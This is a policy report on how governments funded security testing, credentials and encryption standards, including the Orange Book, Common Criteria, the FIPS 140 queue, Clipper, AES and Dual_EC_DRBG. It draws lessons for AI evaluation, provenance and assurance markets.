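# Public Funding of Security Infrastructure and Its Lessons for AI Evaluation, Provenance and Assurance

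## Why governments pay to start security markets

Security infrastructure is the set of shared systems that let strangers deal with each other safely, such as encryption standards, login credentials, laboratories that test products, and signed records of where a file came from. Since the 1980s governments, chiefly those of the United States and Britain, have paid to get these systems built and used. Much of the money was seed funding, which starts a market or tool that others will later pay for. Some of the results are now in almost every phone and web browser, while others disappeared when the funding stopped. In the last few years governments have used similar funding to test advanced AI, trace where models and media come from, and build a market for independent checks on the companies that make it.

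Firms sell plenty of security products without government help, so governments need a reason to pay for security. Economists and security engineers usually give three reasons. Much of the benefit of security goes to people other than the buyer. Buyers cannot tell good security from bad. And a lot of security technology is nearly useless until many others have it too, so nobody wants to be the first to adopt it.

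### Benefits that fall on others

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, opened *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries could have prevented fraud, but their customers bore the losses, so the banks grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and lost less.

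Home computer owners also have little reason to pay for security that protects other people. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, suggested that an owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect the machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

The security of a shared system depends on how its members' efforts combine. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) illustrates this with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. If two champions settle the war, it depends on the best knight, and in a war of attrition it depends on everyone's total effort. In a model by Varian that the paper describes, when safety depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain per pound spent does the work and everyone else free-rides. When safety depends on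 the weakest member, each new member makes the system less reliable.

Writers on AI risk have made the same argument. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that preparing for AI failures has diffuse benefits, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, restrict a product or pay for standby capacity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that a disaster caused by one careless developer could harm the whole industry, so each firm's competitors bear much of the risk it takes, which gives every firm a reason to take too much.

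### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Anderson explained the second problem using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and when buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers also cannot tell how secure a product is, and Anderson and Moore point out that often even the vendor does not know. Buyers therefore have no reason to pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

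The quality of AI systems may be harder for buyers to judge than that of cars. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI model's capabilities as a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot confirm even after using it, and test scores as a proxy for that quality.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the lemons problem in an experiment. Over ten rounds, participants either made a decision themselves or delegated it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad ("lemons"). With no information about quality, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing one of two quality measures helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though the gain shrank once lemons dominated the market. Showing both measures kept people away from lemons, but they delegated only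 about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This was a simulated market with small tasks, so it is weak evidence about how a hospital buys software. But it suggests that a simple, incomplete quality label can be worth funding, and that even a complete one will not by itself get people to use good systems.

Private firms can also sell labels, and sometimes do it badly. Anderson and Moore cite research by Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those with a certificate from one large vendor. Dubious companies were more eager to buy the certificate.

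### Nobody wants to join first

A customer in a bar shows a driving licence to prove her age. The licensing agency, which checked her identity and date of birth, is the issuer, and she is the user. The bar is the relying party, an organisation that accepts a credential, label or test result from someone else and acts on it. (The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, uses "credential service provider" for the issuer and "subscriber" for the user.) The bar needs no records of its own, and the arrangement works because so many of its customers carry a licence anyway.

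Few people will bother to get a new credential until they can use it somewhere, and few businesses will accept it until people have it. Credit cards had to overcome this problem, and Anderson notes that they took almost two decades to take off. Websites in the US trusted identities program were also slow to accept outside logins. *NSTIC Pilots* (Megas, Lam and colleagues, 2015), the program's own account, reports that some pilot projects made progress by starting with users already enrolled.

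Ozment and Schechter (2006) model the problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Each possible adopter *i* faces a fixed cost *c*ᵢ and gets a benefit *b*ᵢ(*A*) that depends on the set *A* of people who have already joined and never falls when others join. People can wait, so each joins only once *b*ᵢ(*A*) is greater than *c*ᵢ. If nobody's benefit exceeds their cost while the network is empty, it stays empty, even where a large group would all gain by joining together.

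Technologies that prove who sent a message face a worse adoption problem. An unsigned message may be a forgery, or it may come from an honest person who has not adopted signatures. Early adopters therefore pay for the technology but get almost no protection unless they reject unsigned messages, which cuts them off from all the honest people who have not adopted it.

Some technologies spread without a mandate or subsidy. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers securely, spread because an organisation got nearly the full benefit from using it internally. Ozment and Schechter also record a broader objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who see network effects everywhere but little evidence that they cause markets to fail, since private deals, property rights or government action can deal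 with the spillovers. The case for public money depends largely on whether any single organisation can capture enough of the benefit itself. That case is strongest for something like a login that the general public would use at thousands of unrelated websites, because it is hard to see which organisation would capture enough of the benefit.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any real program. A website is considering whether to accept a digital credential, which would cost £100,000 a year and bring in £2 a year for each user who already holds one. If *c* is the cost, *s* the subsidy and *b* the benefit per user, the site breaks even at (*c* − *s*) ÷ *b* users. Without a subsidy, that is 100,000 ÷ 2, or 50,000 users. This number is the critical mass, above which accepting the credential is profitable without a subsidy.

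A grant of £80,000 a year cuts the site's own cost to £20,000 and its break-even point to 10,000 users. Suppose the site joins at that point and the number of users grows by 10,000 a year. After two years there are 30,000 users, the government has spent £160,000, and the grant ends. The site now earns £60,000 a year against a cost of £100,000, so it leaves. Two more years of funding, at another £160,000, would have brought the number of users to 50,000, enough for the site to break even without a grant. Its departure also makes the credential less useful to the 30,000 people who have it, and therefore less attractive to the next site.

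Other kinds of help would change the position at 30,000 users:

| Situation | Yearly cost of accepting | Break-even | Result at 30,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | £100,000 | 50,000 users | Loses £40,000 |
| £80,000 grant | £20,000 | 10,000 users | Gains £40,000 |
| Free public software halves the cost | £50,000 | 25,000 users | Gains £10,000 |
| £50,000 yearly fine for refusing | £100,000 | 25,000 users | Loses £40,000, but refusing costs £50,000 |

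Ozment and Schechter distinguish rewards to individual adopters from spending that lowers the cost for everyone. The free software in the table lowers the cost for everyone, and the saving lasts after the grant ends if someone keeps the software working and secure. That requires maintenance funding, which governments budget separately from development, if at all.

The flat £2 figure makes the program look better than it would under the model Ozment and Schechter prefer, in which the benefit of belonging to a network grows with the logarithm of its size. In that model each new user adds less than the one before, so the last £40,000 of benefit takes many more users than the first £40,000.

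### What a government can do

A grant is the most direct tool and the easiest to stop. American agencies often use a cooperative agreement, a grant under which the agency takes part in the work and reviews it as it proceeds. The money can go to an issuer, to relying parties or to whoever writes the shared software. The example above gives some idea of how much the choice of recipient matters.

Testing schemes try to solve the lemons problem by having laboratories check products against government requirements. Anderson warned about who pays for the checks. Under the Orange Book, the American criteria for secure computer systems, the government both evaluated products and relied on the results. Under the European scheme that came next, and then the international Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories and could choose the most lenient one. Accreditation, formal recognition that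 a testing body is competent, was supposed to keep the laboratories honest. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. This is one expert's experience from disputes, where failures are to be expected, but the incentive he describes is clear.

In an open competition, the government publishes what it needs, takes designs from anyone and lets rivals attack the entries in public before it picks a winner. The United States chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now the usual cipher for everyday data, this way. A competition improves the design and gives outsiders some reason to trust a standard a government has chosen.

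Governments are also big customers. A purchasing rule makes a product or test a condition of selling to the state. Ozment and Schechter class such rules as partial mandates, which force some users to adopt in the hope that the rest will follow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to require AI audits in procurement, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense. But other users do not always follow. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use encrypted web connections, and merchants did, but in 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 of the necessary certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

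A legal mandate on everyone stops potential adopters from waiting for others to go first. If the first adopter gains nothing else from adopting, the penalty has to exceed the full cost of adoption. No government can impose such a mandate on the whole internet.

Finally, the state can run the service and issue the credentials itself. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told the security news site Dark Reading in 2011 that other countries with national identity programs issued credentials through the government or the banks. When the state is the issuer, no one has to wait for a private company to go first, but the state is left with the running costs, the liability and considerable control over how people prove who they are.

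### Adoption, control and survival

An important question about any of these programs is who adopted the result. For credentials, the number of relying parties (the organizations that accept them) is a better measure than the number issued, since an issuer can hand out a million credentials that no business accepts.

Who controls a standard also matters. Microsoft's Passport, a single login for many websites, had 40 million users when Anderson wrote about it, so it would pass any simple test of adoption. But every login went through Microsoft's server, participating sites could not use their own, and Microsoft could gather data on what people bought across all of them. This is an example of standards capture, in which a firm or state agency controls a standard but has different interests from its users. One defence is a trust framework, a set of shared rules that issuers must meet so that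 strangers can rely on their credentials without any one company in the middle.

The last question is what remained in use after the funding ended. A program can close while other people's products still use its software or standard, and an office can stay open for years after everyone has stopped using what it made.

### Evaluation, provenance and assurance

AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Dave and colleagues describe it as shared measurement infrastructure that developers, customers, funders and regulators all use, and note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they test pay them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for treating evaluation as a public good, with publicly funded institutes modelled on national measurement laboratories and legally protected from the firms they test. Several governments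 now run their own testing bodies.

Provenance means checkable records of where a piece of software, a model or a media file came from and how it was changed. It relies mainly on two tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and finding two files with the same string is computationally infeasible. A digital signature uses a private key to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Together they show which key signed a file and whether the file has changed since, but not whether its contents are true. As with an unsigned message, a missing record is hard to interpret, because a photograph without one may be fake or may come from a camera that does not make records.

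AI assurance means measuring, checking and communicating whether an AI system meets stated requirements, and an outside party often does this work. Evaluation supplies part of the evidence, but an assurer may also look at company records, security and staff practices. Brundage and colleagues argue that assurers need access to confidential material because public information is rarely enough to verify a developer's safety claims. Some proposals give the job to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems or models. The assurance market also has a lemons problem. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that the quality of the assurance services now on sale is unclear, and that no existing certification of competence in AI assurance comes from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation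 service.

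## Government testing of secure products, from 1983

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold Top Secret data while people with lower clearances used the same machine. Government experts advised that no existing system could do this safely if some users had no clearance. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes how the Defense Department first paid contractors to build a system that could. The main Air Force project lost its funding in 1976, partly because some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. A few years later Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, pushed the department to publish security requirements and test commercial products against them instead, leaving vendors to build the products.

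In 1981 the Department of Defense opened a testing center inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. In August 1983 the center published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The department reissued it as an official standard in December 1985 (Department of Defense, 1985).

Schaefer writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir of his time as the center's chief scientist, that the center tested products "gratis". Products that passed went on an Evaluated Products List, which vendors could advertise and purchasing officers could write into their specifications. Public money paid for the testing, and the department expected customers, including private companies, to pay for the rest.

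### The classes

The Orange Book had seven classes, and each one included all the requirements of the class below. A report from MITRE, a government research contractor, had instead proposed letting developers pick the requirements that suited their product. Roger Schell, the center's deputy director, argued, and his colleagues agreed, that purchasing officers needed a single scale because they knew how to specify a purchase but could not judge which technical design fit a job.

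The evaluation counts below are sums from Lipner's yearly figures. They include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed a higher class) | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability and a log of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "Secret", which the system enforces | 28 |
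| B2 | Labels on everything, and control of hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | A small security core, separate from other code | 5 |
| A1 | A mathematically verified design | 4 |

A C2 system had to identify each user, let people control who could open their files, and keep a log that tied actions to individuals. It also had to prevent data from a deleted file from appearing in a new one. Lipner notes that these features are common today.

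B2 was much harder to meet than C2, which let anyone who could read a file pass its contents on. A B2 system had to label every file, process and device, and stop Secret information from reaching people without a Secret clearance, whatever its owner wanted. It also had to deal with indirect leaks. The 1982 draft gave the number of free disk pages as an example. A program with access to secrets could fill and empty the disk in a pattern, and an uncleared program could read the message by watching the free space. The vendor also had to supply a model of the system's security policy and strictly control changes to the system.

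The center's staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to start at C2, move up to B1, and then begin the real work at B2 and above.

### Slow evaluations

In 1984 the center gave only a C1 rating to IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes that it had earlier named as an example of a C2 product. Lipner recalls that RACF did not prevent leftover data from appearing in new files. Schaefer says the problem was that customers could turn off the log. In both accounts IBM was trying to protect performance. RACF was the only product the center ever rated C1.

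Later disputes were often about wording. The main writers had worked on computer security for years and thought their terms were clear, but they often disagreed when evaluators asked them what a phrase meant. Evaluators therefore wrote formal interpretations, which took weeks to years of comment and revision. These tended to add requirements, which vendors already under evaluation had to meet. Until an interpretation was final, evaluators could not give firm advice on a design, and a wrong guess was expensive to undo. Evaluators also demanded much fuller design documents than the lower classes seemed to require, so although the testing was free, vendors paid people to write documents that their own developers did not need.

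Schaefer writes that by the time a product passed, the version on sale was several maintenance releases ahead of the one the center had tested. Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor gave up. The center then created a Ratings Maintenance Program, which let vendors carry a rating over to new versions without a full re-evaluation, but only in the lower classes. The center's staff had not agreed on how to do this for B2 and above when Schaefer left.

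### Few buyers

By 1990 the center had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. The government had already tried to create demand with a 1987 policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems within five years. Evaluations increased to a peak of 17 in 1994. Lipner thinks the policy worked by default, because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated and agencies could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated at C2.

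But a buyer could choose a product that had once passed and still not be using an evaluated system. In Faigin's *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), one participant in the program wrote that most evaluated products came in configurations too limited for the real world, and that the slogan did nothing to put evaluated products into use. Schaefer could not even get the center's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use products on their own list, and they also avoided the C2 version of Windows NT during the C2 campaign. Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, said in Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002) that the government had long asked for evaluations but "kept granting waivers on procurements".

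Systems at B2 and above sold very badly. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for PCs, and gave it to a consulting firm rather than keep selling it. Purchasing rules also limited sales. When the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a purchasing officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because Multics was the only B2 system on the list. Other customers asked for A1 systems for sites where everyone already had clearance for nearly all the data. At least one wanted A2, a class that the writers of the criteria had dropped because nobody could meet it.

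The label rules were also hard to use. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found a system built on them almost unusable. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not want the rules either. In 2014 only one of the high-security products was still on sale, a descendant of Honeywell's SCOMP.

Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's work on secure software development. In his view the negatives appear to outweigh the positives, because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built products. Schaefer blames the slow evaluations and the shortage of experienced evaluators more than the book itself. He thinks the government had to publish something like it by the 1980s, since vendors would not build trusted systems without a standard to test against. He also prefers its fixed classes to the flexible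 criteria that came later.

The participant in Faigin's collection who criticised the configurations thought the program had failed to produce useful evaluated products but had been a "tremendous success" in teaching security to commercial engineers, who took the knowledge with them from company to company. Faigin adds that Microsoft had to give Windows NT, the basis of today's Windows, stronger security to meet C2. If so, this is the program's most widely used result. Lipner is less sure that the program was responsible, since vendors might have added the same features anyway.

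### Paid laboratories and the Common Criteria

Only US vendors could use the American program, so other countries set up their own, and companies that sold in both the US and Europe needed two evaluations. In the 1990s governments combined their rules into an international standard, the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart.

The United States also stopped testing most products for free. Vendors now pay accredited commercial laboratories, as the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ* (1998) describes. In 1997 the NSA and NIST set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to run the new arrangement. NIST accredits the laboratories, and NIAP checks their reports and issues certificates. The vendor chooses the laboratory and negotiates the price, which is the incentive problem Anderson warned about.

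A Common Criteria certificate means that a product meets the security claims its vendor wrote in a document called a security target. Governments can also publish protection profiles, which set minimum requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. In the original scheme, levels from 1 to 7 showed how deeply the laboratory had checked the product, and member countries accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. By 2006, a vendor could therefore pay for one evaluation and sell in 22 countries. The recognition arrangement had 35 members in July 2025. Mutual recognition has outlasted everything else in the Orange Book program, and Lipner thinks its benefits may yet change his verdict.

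Much of the American demand came from a stricter purchasing rule. From July 2002, agencies buying commercial security products for national security systems had to choose evaluated ones. "They really mean it now," Davidson said. The *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003), which explains the rule, prohibits blanket waivers but allows individual deferrals, normally for up to a year. It also notes that slow evaluations could make full compliance impossible. Even so, the US list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation.

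The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006) and found benefits. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some advantage. NIAP officials said that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products.

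The Orange Book's problems persisted, though. Ten of the 18 agencies complained that the listed versions were out of date, and seven could not find the kind of product they needed. Besides paying a fee that depended on the laboratory, the level and the number of features tested, vendors spent about six months on average preparing paperwork before testing could begin. One laboratory had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. NIAP was also short of staff. In a single year it lost about ten of the people who checked laboratory reports, and replacements needed 12 to 24 months of training, while five to seven new products arrived every month.

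GAO also found that nobody could show whether the scheme made products safer. Laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors that kept them from sharing the flaws they found, and NIAP had not collected even summary figures. Vendors could drop a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, so the average of two or three fixes is hard to interpret.

From the late 1990s, independent researchers found security holes in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's main focus, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It now runs narrower tests of specified features.

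Narrow tests can still miss serious flaws, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) explains. Ivanti sells software that lets staff connect to their organisation's network remotely. In October 2023, a laboratory searched public records for known flaws in two Ivanti products, and it finished its reports in December. In January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws that let attackers bypass its login checks, and the US cybersecurity agency ordered civilian agencies to act at once. The laboratory did some retesting on 6 February with Ivanti's patches installed. Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw on 8 February, and NIAP certified both products on 23 February.

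NIAP officials told the inspectors they had not known about the fifth flaw. The inspectors warned them in May 2024, but the products were still on the approved list on 30 July 2025. Officials said they had no policy that allowed them to remove a product over new flaws, although NIAP's own manual says the director will withdraw a certificate when a product no longer meets its criteria. The inspectors also found that the vendor and laboratory choose which features to test, and that the list did not make clear which ones they had left out. NIAP revised its rules on flaws in May 2025. According to *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, by the security testing company atsec, mainly "crucial" flaws now keep a product off the list.

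### FIPS 140 and its queue

FIPS 140 is a federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST staff review the results and issue a certificate. The standard is much narrower than the Common Criteria. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, and a 2002 law, the Federal Information Security Management Act, removed their power to waive such standards. The 2002 rule for national security systems also accepts FIPS 140 certificates. A vendor that wants these customers needs a certificate even if its private customers don't care about it, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung all had modules in the validation queue in November 2026. The requirement was also an obstacle for some pilot projects in the US trusted identities program.

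NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 has 181 modules, nine of which have no public details. The table counts the other 172 by the stages described on NIST's *Modules In Process* page.

| Stage | Modules | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Paying NIST's fee | 3 | Laboratory, NIST billing |
| Correcting the submission after a first check | 13 | Laboratory |
| Waiting for review | 13 | NIST |
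| In review | 69 | NIST |
| Answering reviewers' comments | 52 | Laboratory |
| Checking those answers | 19 | NIST |
| Final checks | 3 | Both |

Some products appear more than once. Google's BoringCrypto, for example, has four entries.

Nine of the 13 modules waiting for review had been at that stage for less than five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had waited between 11 and 16 months, possibly because of an unpaid fee, since NIST will not begin a review until the laboratory has paid. No module had been in its current review for much more than four months. But the list gives only the date each module reached its current stage, so it understates the total wait. For example, Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reported that a module from SafeLogic, an encryption software company, had passed its laboratory tests and gone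 to NIST on 19 May. More than six months later, NIST was still checking answers to its comments.

Earlier waits were much longer. NIST began reviewing modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, and only 19 had finished when the consultancy Corsec wrote *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded with interim validations for modules submitted before 2024. One module spent at least 1,177 days on the list, 721 of them in the "finalization" stage, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. That case is extreme, and vendors and laboratories cause some of the delays.

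NIST hopes to automate part of the process. In January, *NIST Seeks Feedback on Plans to Automate Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Rivers, 2026) reported that a NIST center was asking for comments on its plans. The automation project has also had delays. NIST finalized the project's September 2024 status report only in the run-up to a 2026 conference, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*.

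Faster reviews would not solve the problem of patches. A certificate covers a specific version of a module, and a vendor that changes the code may need NIST's approval again. *Two Certs, No Limits*, a roadmap from the encryption software company wolfSSL, lists version 5.2.3, which the company submitted in November 2025, and version 5.2.4, which was still in testing and needed its own submission. A vendor may be able to fix a flaw in a validated module in days, but the fixed version may not count as validated until NIST approves it. Agencies then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate.

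## Who controls an encryption standard, 1993 to 2026

A FIPS 140 certificate shows that a product uses approved encryption correctly, so it matters who approves the algorithm. In the United States, NIST approves algorithms, and until the late 1990s it generally relied on the NSA to judge their strength. The NSA also breaks codes, so it has a reason to want standards it can break.

In the early 1990s the main encryption standard was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dated from 1977. Banks around the world used it to protect card PINs and money transfers. Smid (2021), who ran NIST's project to replace DES, recounts in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that critics had called its 56-bit key too short from the start.

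### The Clipper chip

The police worried that ordinary people would soon have encryption strong enough to defeat wiretaps. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that let the government decrypt the calls. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the DES models. In return the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

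The White House announced Clipper in April 1993, a tamper-resistant chip that ran a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, so an attacker would have to try about 17 million times as many keys as with DES. But the government would hold a copy of each chip's unique key, an arrangement called key escrow.

Before a call, the two chips exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, a locked copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum. A "family key" common to all the chips encrypted the whole block. To listen to a call, agents would:

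1. Record the call and the block that came with it.
2. Decrypt the block with the family key, which revealed the serial number.
3. Give the serial number to two escrow agencies, each of which held one share of that chip's key.
4. Combine the shares, unlock the key for the call, and decrypt the recording.

A chip refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid block, so that users could not simply leave the block out.

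In 1994 Matt Blaze, a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around this check using a sample card that the NSA had given him. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's key, so it could not verify that the serial number or the locked copy was genuine. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks on a chip until one passed. The other person's chip would accept that block too, and the call would go ahead with strong encryption, but agents who decrypted the block would find nothing useful in it.

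NIST replied that June in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that finding a fake block took 28 minutes, too long for a phone call, and that the method did not expose anyone's conversations. It accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature, but thought such a person would more likely use a different encryption product. Critics of the whole scheme had been making nearly the same point, that criminals had little reason to choose a system the government had announced it could decrypt.

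Outsiders could not examine Skipjack, so the government asked five experts to study it in private. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but Smid says their finding changed few minds.

The government had a lot of leverage over manufacturers because American law treated encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Clipper was strong encryption that they could export. But many manufacturers doubted that foreign customers would buy products with an American back door, and AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw he found. Encryption was becoming almost free in software, while Clipper required special hardware. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules, and by 2001 it had virtually abandoned key escrow.

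### The AES competition

Meanwhile, public attacks were exposing the weakness of DES. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found another in 56 hours. NIST needed a replacement, but Clipper had made companies suspicious of government designs, and NIST had no power to make anyone use its standards. It also had no money for outside research, and a contract would probably have gone to a single vendor. It decided to hold a contest with no prize beyond the honor of winning, which would also give cryptographers new designs to attack in their papers.

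| Date | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Public workshop on requirements | Participants want 128-bit and 256-bit keys to be mandatory |
| September 1997 | Call for designs | Entries must be public and free of royalties worldwide |
| June 1998 | Deadline | 21 packages, of which 15 are complete |
| August 1998 to August 1999 | Round 1, with public attacks and two conferences | Five finalists |
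| August 1999 to May 2000 | Round 2, with closer study and a third conference | 136 sets of public comments |
| October 2000 | NIST's choice | Rijndael |
| December 2001 | Approval | Rijndael becomes the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) |

The 15 entries came from designers in 12 countries. Few academics attended the 1997 workshop on NIST's campus, so NIST held its later conferences alongside established cryptography meetings. About 200 people came to each conference.

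Security was NIST's most important criterion in choosing the AES. NIST also considered cost, which included licensing, speed and memory, and features such as simplicity and whether the cipher ran well on many kinds of device. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) explains why NIST did not combine these criteria into a score. People disagreed about how to weight them, and any formula NIST chose by itself would have looked unfair.

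Public attacks did much to narrow the field in the first round. By the second conference, in Rome, cryptographers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 designs. NIST asked attendees which designs should go forward. The top five, by "yes" votes minus "no" votes, were Rijndael (76), RC6 (73), Twofish (61), MARS (52) and Serpent (45). The sixth had 14. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but it chose the same five finalists.

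IBM entered MARS, and RSA Laboratories entered RC6. Ross Anderson was one of Serpent's designers, and two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed Rijndael. At the last conference, someone asked a panel of the finalists' designers which cipher they would choose other than their own. Rijmen picked RC6. The other four picked Rijndael, on condition that it got at least 18 rounds, the repeated scrambling steps that make a cipher harder to break. Rijndael had between 10 and 14, and NIST did not add any.

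The rivals' support for Rijndael was qualified, but they had several reasons to accept the result. The submitters tended to think that all five finalists were strong enough, so the choice came down to performance, and Rijndael was consistently fast on almost every platform. NIST had published the rules in advance, and it published all the comments before it decided. Some people in Europe had expected NIST to choose the design from IBM, its old partner on DES, but it chose a foreign one.

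The NSA did not enter a design. NIST had worried that an NSA win would make the contest look rigged. It had also worried that the NSA might find a classified weakness in one of the entries, which would force NIST to drop the design without saying why. The two agencies discussed this problem and found no good solution, but it never arose.

AES is the preferred cipher for Wi-Fi, and many processors have special instructions for it. NIST's testing program validated more than 5,770 AES implementations between 2001 and 2021, compared with fewer than 700 for DES in three decades. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, a use NIST had not planned.

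A 2018 study for NIST estimated the economic benefit at $250 billion, about 1,976 times NIST's costs, which it valued at $127 million. That estimate is weak because it extrapolates from a survey of companies and agencies. Smid reports the study's results for three methods. The 74 respondents who supplied usable figures had benefits worth 28.6 times the cost. Extending the estimate to all 169 respondents raised the ratio to 70.2, and extending it to every economic sector with at least ten respondents raised it to 1,976. Bruce Schneier, who helped design Twofish, wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study. But even the lowest ratio would make AES a very good investment.

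### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the others.

The generator relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

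1. It calculates *s*Q and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It calculates *s*P and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose the person who chose the constants picked a number *d* in private and set P = *d*Q. Nobody else can find *d*. But this person can now predict the generator after seeing one block of its output:

1. The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so they try all 65,536 possibilities and get a short list of candidates for the point *s*Q.
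2. They multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, which gives the next secret number.
3. They check the candidates against the next block of output, and from then on they can calculate everything that the generator produces, including encryption keys.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed this at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had chosen the constants this way, and there was no way to tell. NIST left the generator in the standard. Users could make their own constants, but vendors who wanted a FIPS 140 certificate had to use the published ones.

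In September 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through. NIST told people to stop using the generator, and later removed it. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security, a large encryption company, $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a toolkit that other companies built into their products. RSA had started using it in 2004, before NIST approved it, and according to Reuters the NSA then cited this use to argue for approval. RSA denied ever taking on a project with the intention of weakening its products.

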